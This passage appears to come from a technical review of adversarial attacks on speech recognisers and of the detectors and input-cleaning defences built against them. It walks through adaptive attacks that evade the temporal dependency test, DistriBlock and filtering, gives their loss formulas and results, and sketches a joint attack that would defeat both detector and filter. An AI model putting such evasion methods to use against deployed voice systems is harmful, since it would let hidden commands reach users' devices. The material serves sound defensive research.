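The result resembles Dörr and colleagues' experiment with frame shifts. In both cases, the original noise was fragile because one condition stayed fixed during the optimisation. In their experiment it was the position of the frames, and here it was the end of the recording. Once the attacker varied that condition, the search found noise that no longer depended on it. The dependence that the detector measured came from how the attacker computed the noise, so adversarial audio need not have it.

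*WaveGuard (2021)*, a later defence paper, cites a re-evaluation as showing that the detector is ineffective. But researchers still use the detector as a test, and *Whispering Under the Eaves* ran it with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75%.

### Why the original evaluation missed it

Tramèr and colleagues first suspected that the problem was the single weight c, which scales both the loss for the full recording and the loss for its first part. Two separate weights would let the attacker give more weight to whichever transcript was further from its target. But their own attack also weighted the losses equally and succeeded every time, so the single weight cannot have been the decisive problem.

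Tramèr and colleagues also suspected the falling cap on the noise in Carlini and Wagner's code, which is hard to debug. The standard program lowers the cap as soon as the full transcript matches the target. If Yang and colleagues kept that rule, the program could have lowered the cap before the partial transcripts were right, leaving too little noise to correct them. Tramèr and colleagues could not check this because the code for the adaptive attacks was not public.

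The published formula suggests another possible cause. If tₖ is a fixed share of the target, the attack must fit exactly half of the sentence into the first half of the recording. The detector only checks that the partial transcript matches the opening of the full one, whatever its length, so the combination attack may have solved a harder problem than necessary.

The results also suggest that the optimisation did not fully meet several goals at once. As the attack covered more cuts, the detector's score for the cut at one half rose from 0.607 to 0.736, although the attack covered that cut in every case. With enough steps and no limit on the noise, additional cuts should have made the noise louder without making the attack easier to detect.

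### Reducing the network's use of its memory

Liu and Ditzler took a different approach to evading the detector. Each gate in an LSTM adds two contributions, W·xₜ from the current input and U·h from the neighbouring state. In the backward LSTM, that state carries information from later sound. If the transcript depended only on the current input, removing the end of the recording would have little effect on the transcript of the rest.

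Their attack therefore adds a third term to Carlini and Wagner's two goals of reaching the target and keeping the noise small:

Φ₂ = Σ over gates and frames of (‖U·h‖² − ‖W·x‖²)

Lowering this term weakens the contribution of the state and strengthens that of the input. With Φ₁ for the two original goals together, the published objective is

α · Φ₁/(Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α) · Φ₂/(Φ₁ + Φ₂)

The attack cannot have used this formula exactly as written. At α = 0.5 the formula always equals 0.5, so its gradient is zero and the noise would never change, yet Liu and Ditzler report successful results at that setting. The program may have treated the denominators as fixed scaling factors at each step, which would make the objective an ordinary weighted sum.

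They attacked 100 Common Voice recordings and compared their results with those for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector's scores for the older attack come from Yang and colleagues.

| | Carlini and Wagner | Liu and Ditzler, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, WER | 0.936 | 0.662 |
| AUROC, CER | 0.916 | 0.622 |
| CER against the target | 4% | 9% |
| Relative loudness | −45 dB | −30 dB |

From the first half of the audio alone, the model transcribed one of the new recordings as "helo google please cancel m", while it transcribed the older attack's recording for the same target as "strage inlee". But the detector still did better than chance, and the new attack's noise was 15 dB louder than the older one's, with a peak more than five times as high.

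The extra loudness could explain part of the improvement. Carlini and Wagner's own recordings survived random noise and compression better when the perturbation was louder, and louder perturbations may also survive cuts better. A comparison at equal loudness would show how much the new term contributes. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector completely with 1 dB of extra loudness, so an attacker who can optimise the partial transcripts directly gains little by controlling the network's memory.

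### Noise in proportion to the speech

Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020), limited the noise at each sample to a fixed share of the speech at that sample:

|δᵢ / xᵢ| < B

They mostly used B = 0.2. An audio sample with a value of 5,000 can then change by up to 1,000 units and one with a value of 50 by up to 10, while a sample of zero cannot change. After each gradient step, the attack clips the noise back to these limits, whose main benefit is quieter pauses.

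The target was Wav2letter+, a recogniser with 17 convolutional layers, CTC output and no recurrence. One full recording produced the transcript "transfer to bob ten dollars", and its first half produced "transfer to bob". The detector's AUROC depended heavily on where the recording was cut.

| Cut | WER | CER | Length of the matching opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.609 |
| 2/3 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.885 |
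| 3/4 | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.835 |
| 4/5 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| 5/6 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.766 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that most of the scores lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Nine of the 15 do, but a defender who compared the transcript of the first two thirds of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript would still catch many attacks.

They attribute the low scores to noise that preserves temporal dependency, but the experiment does not establish this. Their figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack are identical to Yang and colleagues' LibriSpeech results, which come from DeepSpeech. A convolutional network such as Wav2letter+ has no backward state, and each output depends on a limited stretch of sound, so a cut affects only the outputs near it. The detector might have done just as badly against the standard attack on Wav2letter+.

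Zhang and colleagues also measure temporal dependency differently, as the correlation between the altered waveform and the original. The correlation was at least 0.99 for their recordings, compared with about 0.92 for Carlini and Wagner's. This shows that the altered sound keeps the shape of the speech, but it doesn't show that the recogniser's transcript of the first half will match the first part of its transcript of the whole.

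### Kenansville and the Google recogniser

The Kenansville attack, which removes faint components of the speech, was not designed to evade this detector. Abdullah and colleagues tested the detector against it on Google's speech service, using 266 attacked and 534 clean recordings of English sentences, cut in half. The detector's AUROC was 0.527, almost the same as guessing.

The attack removes faint components throughout the recording, without trying to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. The first half is therefore degraded in much the same way with or without the second. If the recogniser mistranscribes a word in the full recording, it can easily make the same error when given only the first half, and the detector then finds no mismatch.

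Abdullah and colleagues had to remove the 20% of attacked recordings for which the service returned no text. Their full and partial transcripts were both empty, so the mismatch was zero, as it would be for perfectly consistent clean speech. An attack that makes a recogniser return no text would therefore pass the test, unless the defender treated missing text as a warning.

The experiment does not show whether the attack or the recogniser caused the low score. Google's model is private, and if it is one-directional, the detector would have little to measure for any attack. Abdullah and colleagues did not test a conventional targeted attack on the Google service. They instead compare their score of 0.527 with the 0.936 that Yang and colleagues reported for DeepSpeech.

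## Detecting an attack from the token probabilities: DistriBlock

The temporal dependency detector compares finished transcripts. The probabilities behind a transcript can also reveal an attack, even when the text looks normal. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the quietest noise that produces the target, so the target's tokens may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives. On DeepSpeech, the target appeared while its total probability was still tiny.

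In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues tested this idea on a hybrid recogniser for spoken digits. They measured the network's uncertainty in every frame, took the highest value in each recording, and learned the normal range from 1,000 clean recordings. With an ordinary network, the AUROC was 0.989 for louder attacks and 0.997 for quieter ones. Three networks that make several predictions for each frame did about as well with the same measure. Measures of how much those predictions disagreed were unreliable, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.99.

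In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) extended the approach to recognisers with full vocabularies. Their detector works with any model that outputs a probability for every token at each step.

### Six measures of one step

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is

H(p) = −Σ over tokens i of p(i) · ln p(i)

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a recogniser has four tokens. A confident step gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so its entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.17. An uncertain step with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28, close to the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39.

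Three simpler measures are the highest, lowest and median probability at the step.

| Measure | Confident step | Uncertain step |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Highest probability | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Median probability | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Lowest probability | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both choose the same token, so greedy decoding would hide the difference.

The last two measures compare the distribution p at one step with the distribution q at the next. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

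D(p‖q) = Σ over tokens i of p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

It is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and its value changes if p and q trade places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½·D(p‖m) + ½·D(q‖m)

It can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

### From steps to a verdict

A recording has many steps, so DistriBlock takes the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each measure over all steps. The six measures therefore give 24 scores. The "mean-median" score, for example, is the median token probability at each step, averaged over all steps.

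The simplest detector fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to a single score measured on clean recordings, and flags any recording whose score is improbable under that curve. It requires no examples of attacks. Because it flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, it can also flag a recording when the recogniser's confidence is unusually high.

A second type of detector takes a majority vote among the best 3, 5, 7 or 9 Gaussian detectors. The third is a small neural network with three layers of 72 nodes. Pizarro and colleagues trained it on 80 clean recordings and 80 made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. This detector added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics card.

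### Seven models and five attacks

Pizarro and colleagues tested seven recognisers in four languages. The three they call "LSTM" models, one Italian and two English, follow the LAS design, with recurrent layers in both the audio network and the text decoder, so each output step is a piece of text with no fixed length in the audio. Two Transformer models also output text token by token. Only the two wav2vec 2.0 models, for Mandarin and German, have CTC output, where each step is an audio frame. Unlike DeepSpeech, none of the seven combines recurrent layers with pure CTC output.

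For each test, the researchers used 100 clean recordings of at most five seconds and an attacked version of each. The targeted attacks were Carlini and Wagner's attack and the version of it that hides its noise under louder sounds. The untargeted attacks were projected gradient descent, a genetic search and the Kenansville attack. Each target sentence had as many tokens as the original transcript, so the tests did not cover unusually dense targets.

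The table shows the results for the English LSTM model without a language model. The last column comes from a fixed threshold that the researchers chose using Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack | Word error rate | AUROC, Gaussian (mean-median) | AUROC, neural network | AUROC, temporal dependency | Attacks the Gaussian missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1% against target | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 3 of 100 |
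| Masked noise | 1% against target | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 3 of 100 |
| Projected gradient descent | 95% against speech | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.674 | 48 of 100 |
| Kenansville | 50% against speech | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.755 | 35 of 100 |
| Genetic search | 25% against speech | 0.497 | 0.681 | 0.505 | 99 of 100 |

Across the seven models, the Gaussian detector averaged 0.989 on Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.953 for temporal dependency. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, a later study from the same group, reported AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99 for DistriBlock on twelve models, including versions of Whisper. On the three recurrent models among them, DistriBlock scored 0.96 or 0.97 and temporal dependency 0.81 to 0.83. The temporal dependency test also failed on recordings of one or two words, which the researchers had to leave out of its results.

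Another advantage of DistriBlock over the prefix test is that it does not need later sound to influence earlier text. It could therefore in principle work on a one-directional recogniser with greedy decoding, where the prefix test cannot. However, it needs the token probabilities, which outside users do not have if a service returns only text.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the AUROCs suggest. Pizarro and colleagues say they chose thresholds to aim for at most 1% false positives. But their detailed counts make sense only if "positive" means clean audio, because the Gaussian detector's true positives change when noisy speech replaces clean speech but not when one attack replaces another. The 1% therefore limits missed attacks rather than false alarms.

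On this reading, the Gaussian detector raised no false alarms on clean recordings for the English LSTM model in the table. For the other English LSTM model, which has a language model, it flagged 33 of 100 clean recordings. The average false alarm rate across the seven models was 12%, or 20% when the genuine speech had background noise. Noise makes a recogniser's predictions less certain even when no attacker added it. A service that receives mostly genuine speech would need a more lenient threshold, which would let more attacks through.

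### Why untargeted attacks are harder to detect

A targeted attack has to replace the whole transcript with text that the speech does not support, whereas an untargeted attack can leave most of it unchanged. The genetic search made the English LSTM model get about a quarter of the words wrong, so most steps probably looked normal. Suppose a recording has 12 steps, three of them as uncertain as the example above and the rest confident. The mean entropy is then (3 × 1.28 + 9 × 0.17)/12, or about 0.45, compared with 1.28 if the attack affects every step. A clean recording with a few mumbled words could have the same mean entropy.

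Taking the maximum over steps instead of the mean would avoid this dilution, but a single unclear name in clean speech can also produce a very uncertain step.

Projected gradient descent is harder to explain this way, because it ruined nearly every word. However, its goal is to raise the loss for the correct token, and a confident error raises that loss more than uncertainty does. With four tokens, an output step that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. A step that gives a wrong token 0.97 and the correct one 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The attack can therefore push the model past uncertainty and into confident errors.

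The results on other models fit this explanation and show that a model's uncertainty does not depend only on how much an attack damages the text. Projected gradient descent raised the WER to about 100% on both the English Transformer and the English LSTM with a language model. The Gaussian detector's AUROC was 0.998 on the LSTM but 0.750 on the Transformer, where it missed all 100 attacks at the chosen threshold.

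Recognisers can also make confident mistakes without an attack. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tried to detect hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the audio, from three values that Whisper uses to check its own output. One is the average log-probability of the tokens. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 23.6%.

Pizarro and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks matter less because they are generally less dangerous and people can easily hear the noise, but they ran no listening test. On the English LSTM model, the noise from the untargeted genetic search peaked at −33.6 dB relative to the speech, almost the same as the −33.3 dB of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio over short stretches of the recording, differed more, at 6.5 dB for the genetic search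 and 14.9 dB for the targeted attack. The genetic noise is probably easier to hear, but the size of the difference depends on the measure.

### Uncertainty within a step and change between steps

Pizarro and colleagues included the two divergences because speech changes gradually and neighbouring frames often produce the same token. They expected clean speech to have similar distributions from one step to the next, and attack noise to disrupt that similarity. The divergences were weaker evidence of an attack than uncertainty within single steps. The table shows AUROCs for Carlini and Wagner's attack, averaged over the seven models on the recordings used to choose the scores.

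| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the median probability | 0.987 |
| Mean entropy | 0.987 |
| Mean of the highest probability | 0.962 |
| Mean Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.916 |
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.672 |

For five of the seven models, the reason for using the divergences does not really apply. The LSTM and Transformer models output a new token at each step, so large changes in the probabilities are normal. If a confident model switches from one token to another, and its probabilities go from (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01), the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 4.39. If an uncertain model goes from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence is only 0.03. An attack that makes the model less confident can therefore make the output look smoother than it does for clean speech.

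The two wav2vec models are a fairer test because their steps are frames, but the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence still reached only 0.812 for Mandarin and 0.593 for German. CTC output may explain this too, since it tends to consist of isolated spikes between blanks, and each spike is an abrupt change even in clean speech.

The mean Kullback-Leibler divergence did much better on these models, at 0.951 and 0.984. Its formula divides by the next step's probabilities, so it is very sensitive to how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are, which is a sign of certainty within a single step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is much less sensitive to those tiny values. The high Kullback-Leibler scores are therefore not clear evidence that attacks disturb the transitions between frames.

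Pizarro and colleagues could not explain why the median works so well. With 1,000 tokens, the median is the probability of a token that is almost certainly irrelevant. It rises when probability shifts from the plausible tokens to all the others, a change that cannot be identified from the highest probability alone. The median could therefore be a sensitive sign of unfamiliar sound, but nobody has tested this explanation.

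Frame-by-frame output also affects which summary statistic works. On the Mandarin wav2vec model, mean entropy reached 0.985 but median entropy only 0.874, while both reached 0.978 on the German model. Mandarin has fewer characters per second than German has letters, so more of its frames are probably blanks. The median would then reflect a blank frame, which the attack hardly needs to change, while the mean still includes the few frames that carry text.

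These scores detect a standard targeted attack better when they are computed from the output at single steps than from the changes between steps. None of them measures a recurrent network's internal state, so they don't show how far the noise travels through the network's memory.

### An attacker who knows the detector

For their adaptive attack, Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty to the usual targeted loss:

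minimise 0.7 · (usual attack loss) + 0.3 · |average clean score − score of x + δ|

The attack started from recordings that already produced the target transcript and ran for 1,000 more steps. It kept the cap on the noise fixed for the first 500 steps, then lowered it gradually.

The attack still reached its targets almost every time, and the Gaussian detector's average accuracy fell to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The voting detectors averaged between 50% and 61%, and the neural network averaged 54%.

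An accuracy below 50% is possible because the attack aims at the centre of the bell curve. The scores of genuine recordings spread out on both sides, so attacked recordings can look more typical than real speech. A defender could flag scores that are too close to average, but the attacker could then aim at random points within the normal range.

This required much louder noise. On the English LSTM model, the noise's relative loudness rose from −33 dB to −14 dB, or from about 2% of the speech's peak to 20%. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio fell from 14.9 dB to 0.2 dB, so in a typical stretch of the recording the noise was about as strong as the speech.

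Pizarro and colleagues used this loudness for a second check. They passed each recording through a filter that removes sound above 7 kHz, then through spectral gating, which estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. If the transcripts before and after filtering differed too much, they flagged the recording. For attacks on the Gaussian detector, this check was right 92.4% of the time when it compared words and 93.1% when it compared characters. With noisy genuine speech, the figures were 90.4% and 91.0%. The Mandarin Transformer had the lowest word-based accuracy, 75% with clean speech and 73% with noisy speech. For attacks on the larger voting detectors, the average word-based accuracy was about 88%.

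### Whether evasion needs loud noise

Additional experiments by Pizarro and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that an adaptive attack either remains detectable or becomes loud enough for the filter to catch. In one experiment, the attack matched two scores at once, the mean-median and the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence. The table compares this attack with the ordinary attack and the loud adaptive attack, using the segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The last two columns use the score that worked best for each model.

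| Model | SNR, ordinary attack | SNR, two-score attack | AUROC, two-score attack | SNR, loud attack | AUROC, loud attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 17.8 dB | 16.0 dB | 0.801 | −1.5 dB | 0.335 |
| LSTM, English | 14.9 dB | 14.1 dB | 0.851 | 0.2 dB | 0.295 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 17.5 dB | 17.3 dB | 0.870 | 3.2 dB | 0.425 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 22.2 dB | 21.9 dB | 0.523 | −4.3 dB | 0.375 |
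| wav2vec, German | 20.6 dB | 17.6 dB | 0.444 | −13.0 dB | 0.255 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.9 dB | 27.6 dB | 0.529 | −1.1 dB | 0.285 |
| Transformer, English | 27.9 dB | 22.8 dB | 0.763 | −0.2 dB | 0.250 |

The two-score attack brought the detector to about chance level on three models, including both with CTC output, with at most 4.3 dB of extra noise. The detector kept much of its power on the recurrent models. But another version of the attack, which raised the weight of the penalty by 20% after each success, lowered the AUROC on the English LSTM model to 0.533 at a ratio of 9.5 dB. Its noise was much louder than the ordinary attack's but much quieter than in the main adaptive test, where the ratio was 0.2 dB. The researchers report the filter's accuracy only for the loud attack, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch these quieter ones.

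The noise may have been loud partly because of how the attack was run. While the cap stayed fixed, little in the search favored quiet noise, and only 500 steps were then left to reduce it. When the researchers lowered the cap after every success from the start, the noise stayed quiet but the detector still caught nearly all the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a similar fault in the adaptive attacks on the temporal dependency detector. A better test would lower the cap only when the transcript is right and the score looks normal.

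The 2026 follow-up, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, also found that an adaptive attack can weaken DistriBlock with a smaller increase in noise. Its adaptive attack on three German CTC models cut DistriBlock's AUROC from about 0.96 to between 0.68 and 0.70. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio was about 15 dB, compared with 19 to 20 dB for the ordinary attack.

### An attacker who also knows the filter

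Pizarro and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about both the detector and the filter. Their adaptive attack had no term for the filtered recording, so the accuracies of 92% and 93% were measured against an attacker who knew only about the detector.

The missing attack is easy to write down. If F is the filter, the attacker would add the loss for the filtered audio to the existing objective:

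ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(F(x + δ), t) + penalty for an unusual score

The recogniser should then output the target both before and after filtering, which leaves no mismatch to detect. The same approach defeated the temporal dependency detector, using cut recordings instead of filtered ones. A low-pass filter only computes weighted sums of samples, so gradients pass through it easily. If the spectral gating step blocked the gradients, the attacker could ignore that step when computing them, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression.

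Some attacks survive spectral gating even when they weren't designed to. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that 70% of attacks on a language model that takes audio input still worked after this kind of noise reduction when the attacker supplied the file directly. None worked when a phone had recorded the sound through the air. That model is not a recurrent recogniser, and the attacker did not have to keep its token probabilities looking normal. Meeting all three conditions together might require more noise than meeting any one of them, but it would take an experiment to measure how much more.

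## Cleaning, randomising and compressing the input: defences measured by the standard attacks

Carlini and Wagner's noise usually works only on the exact file they produced. Faint random noise, a shift of half a frame or the loss of the last 5% of the audio can each stop the recogniser from producing the target sentence. A defender can therefore alter every recording slightly before transcription, in the hope of disrupting the attack while still transcribing ordinary speech correctly. The prefix test and DistriBlock can only detect an attack, whereas an alteration that removes the noise would also recover what the speaker said. However, an attacker who knows the alteration can search for noise that survives it.

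### Rounding, smoothing and resampling

In the study that introduced the prefix test, Yang and colleagues also tried three simple alterations on DeepSpeech:

- Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, such as 256 on the 16-bit scale. Samples between −128 and 128 become 0, so faint noise in a pause disappears.
- Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of seven: the sample itself and three on either side.
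- Down-sampling halves the sampling rate to 8 kHz and then restores it, which removes all sound above 4 kHz.

They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 50 LibriSpeech recordings, first against the recogniser alone and then against the recogniser and the alteration together.

| Alteration | WER, clean speech | WER against the speech, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Relative loudness of the noise |
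|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 102.8% | – | −36 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% | 98% | −11 dB |
| Median smoothing | 3.6% | 35.1% | 98% | −24 dB |
| Down-sampling | 11.8% | 41.2% | 92% | −21 dB |

Rounding recovered most of the words under the ordinary attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean speech. It did much worse on Common Voice, where it raised the WER on clean speech from 27.5% to 42.9%, and the WER on attacked speech was still 70.7%. The adaptive attack succeeded on at least 90% of recordings in both datasets.

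The attack had to be adapted for rounding, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to multiples of 256, which pass through the rounding unchanged. They write that human ears can ignore the extra noise, but at −11 dB its peak is 28% of the speech's peak, about 18 times as high as in the attack without the defence.

That figure probably overstates the protection. A sample of 1,100 rounds to 1,024, but adding 60 makes it round to 1,280. The recogniser's input then changes by 256, more than four times the added noise. An attacker could exploit this by pushing samples across the rounding boundaries.

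Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that some defences only deprive the attacker of a useful gradient, while the noise that would fool the model still exists. Seven of nine image defences from one 2018 conference relied on this effect, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

They used two main tools. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the input but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and which Carlini and Wagner used for MP3 compression. For randomised defences, they used expectation over transformation, which Carlini and Wagner had used to make recordings robust to random noise.

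Researchers still use the simple alterations for comparison. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tests its attack against defences including random resampling and reduced bit depth.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label. Noise much stronger than the attacker's makes clean and attacked inputs look almost the same, so the attack should rarely change the result.

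Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted the method to whole sentences:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 or 0.02. If the samples run from −1 to 1, these values equal about 330 and 660 units on the 16-bit scale.
2. Help the recogniser cope, either by training it on noisy speech for one extra pass through the data or by filtering the noisy audio.
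3. Transcribe the result, and repeat with fresh noise until there are 16 transcripts.
4. Merge the transcripts with ROVER, a program that aligns them and takes a vote on each word.

Voting on whole sentences hardly works, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts. If the recogniser gets each word of a ten-word sentence right 80% of the time, independently, a whole transcript is correct only 11% of the time, so on average fewer than two of 16 noisy copies would give the right text. If the 16 copies vote on each word separately, the right word wins an outright majority at any given position 99% of the time, and at all ten positions 93% of the time.

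Voting by word requires knowing which words belong together. If one transcript drops a word, all its later words move up a place, so ROVER leaves a gap:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | open | the | drawer |
| Transcript 2 | open | (gap) | door |
| Transcript 3 | hoping | the | door |
| Vote | open | the | door |

The resulting sentence appears in none of the three transcripts. ROVER also uses the time of each word, and a CTC model helps with this because it assigns every letter to a frame. For their Transformer, Olivier and Raj had to estimate the times less precisely from attention scores.

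With CTC, the outputs can also be merged more simply by averaging the noisy copies' tables before decoding, because every table has the same number of rows. On unattacked speech with σ = 0.01, averaging 100 tables lowered the WER only from 27% to 25%, while ROVER lowered it to 20% with 16 transcripts. Averaging could also let a few copies outweigh the rest if the attack makes the network extremely confident on them. ROVER's gain is smaller than the 80% example suggests, presumably because the noise tends to drown out the same weak words each time.

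Olivier and Raj attacked DeepSpeech 2, the recurrent CTC model, on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They used projected gradient descent with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio for the untargeted attack and Carlini and Wagner's method for the targeted one. Their attacks averaged 16 gradients per step and treated the filter as if it changed nothing.

| Defence | WER, no attack | WER, untargeted at 35 dB | WER, untargeted at 25 dB | Ratio at which the targeted attack worked |
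|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| σ = 0.01, retrained, no vote | 11% | 30% | 57% | 14 dB |
| σ = 0.01, retrained, vote | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| σ = 0.02, retrained, vote | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
| σ = 0.02, filtered, vote | 36% | 40% | 56% | 5 dB |

With random noise of σ = 0.02 and retraining, the targeted attack needed a perturbation of about nine times the amplitude. Almost all of this resistance came from the noise and the retraining. The vote mainly repairs the damage that the random noise does to the recognition of ordinary speech.

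Olivier and Raj conclude that their strongest defence withstands all attacks with inaudible noise. This conclusion is fair for the targeted attack but too strong for the untargeted one. At 35 dB, a level they later classed as roughly imperceptible, the untargeted attack still raised the WER from 14% to 34%. That attack ran for only 50 steps, so a longer one might raise the WER further.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a noisy copy's transcript stays within a chosen WER of some sentence with probability p, above one half, then it still does so more than half the time after any perturbation whose overall size (the square root of its energy) is below

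R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.023. That is a change of about 2.7 units per sample when spread over the 80,000 samples of a five-second recording. If the speech has a typical level of 1,000 units, the guarantee covers only noise about 51 dB below the speech, while the targeted attack on the undefended model used noise 27 dB below it. Computing p reliably would also take tens of thousands of transcriptions per recording, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible.

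### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise step by step. As a defence, it adds some noise to the input to drown out the attacker's, then removes both. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used such a model to clean the input to DeepSpeech 0.9.3, one of the later versions with a one-directional recurrent layer.

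Like randomised smoothing, the method adds noise to the input. The main difference is that a trained network then removes the noise. Step t of the forward process adds noise with variance βₜ, which starts at 0.0001 and rises by 0.0001 per step. Two steps therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about √0.0003, or 0.017, which lies between the two levels that Olivier and Raj used.

Kühne and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 900 Common Voice recordings. Without the defence, the attack produced the exact target on 71% of short, 91% of medium and 94% of long recordings. They explain the failures by saying they did not check whether the targets were reachable. But CTC's limit on transcript length cannot be the reason, because the target "Open all doors" needs 16 frames, counting the blanks between double letters, and even a one-second recording has 50.

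Two diffusion steps cut the success rate to 0% for all three lengths, but the recogniser did not recover the speech. Its character error rate on attacked recordings was still 54–60%, and its error rate on clean recordings rose from 14–22% to 33–35%. A voice assistant with this defence would no longer carry out the hidden command, but it would also often mistranscribe its owner's speech.

The attack did not take the diffusion model into account. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary adversarial recordings already fail under faint random noise, so the 0% result is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who averages gradients over the random noise and approximates the cleaning network.

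Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues' earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), did attack a cleaning network together with the recogniser. They tested DeepSpeech and a Transformer, and rebuilt the speech with a vocoder. Even under the joint attack, the WER against the attacker's target transcript stayed high. The defence may be good, or the attack may have failed to optimise through the vocoder.

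### Changing the arithmetic

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* changes the number format in which the recogniser computes and leaves the audio unchanged. For each recording, it randomly picks one of three formats that modern hardware supports: 32-bit FP32, 16-bit FP16 or 16-bit BF16. These formats round intermediate results differently, but for most models the choice hardly changes the transcripts of ordinary speech.

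The table shows Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings when the attacker computed the noise in FP32 and the recogniser ran in BF16.

| Recogniser | Target still exact | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC output | 17% | 26% |
| Encoder-decoder with recurrent layers | 23% | 34% |
| Transformer | 43% | 44% |
| Whisper | 39% | 66% |

After the format change, the CTC model failed to produce the exact target most often, but its output kept the most target words. When it missed the exact target, it still produced about seven in ten of the target words, whereas Whisper produced almost none. This may be because a rounding difference can change the symbol in one CTC frame without affecting the others, while a model that generates text token by token continues from its wrong token and can lose the target altogether. But the decoder cannot be the whole explanation,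 because the recurrent model also generates text token by token and kept more than half of the target words.

Choosing the format at random weakens the defence, because one time in three the recogniser uses the format that the attacker prepared for. When the attacker had used FP32, the CTC model returned the exact target on 61% of attempts and the recurrent model on 59%. An attacker who can resubmit the file would need only a few tries. The study measures errors only against the target, so it is unclear how much of the real speech the models transcribed correctly.

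The adaptive attack adds up the losses for all three formats. On three German CTC models, it reached the target every time, and the segmental signal-to-noise ratio fell by only 1 to 2.4 dB. The attack needed much louder noise when the defence was combined with DistriBlock, with ratios between −0.5 and 3.6 dB for the stronger of two combinations. The study did not run the adaptive attack on the recurrent model.

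### Compressing speech with a neural codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short series of codes and rebuilds it with a decoder network. It finds each code by looking up the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Each additional codebook encodes what the earlier ones missed. Using more codebooks preserves more detail in the speech, but may also preserve the attacker's noise.

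Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three codecs in front of small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, neither of which is recurrent. They used only untargeted attacks. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, with noise at −60 dB relative to the speech's peak, Whisper's WER was 38.5% without a defence and 9–11% with a codec. A medium number of codebooks often worked best.

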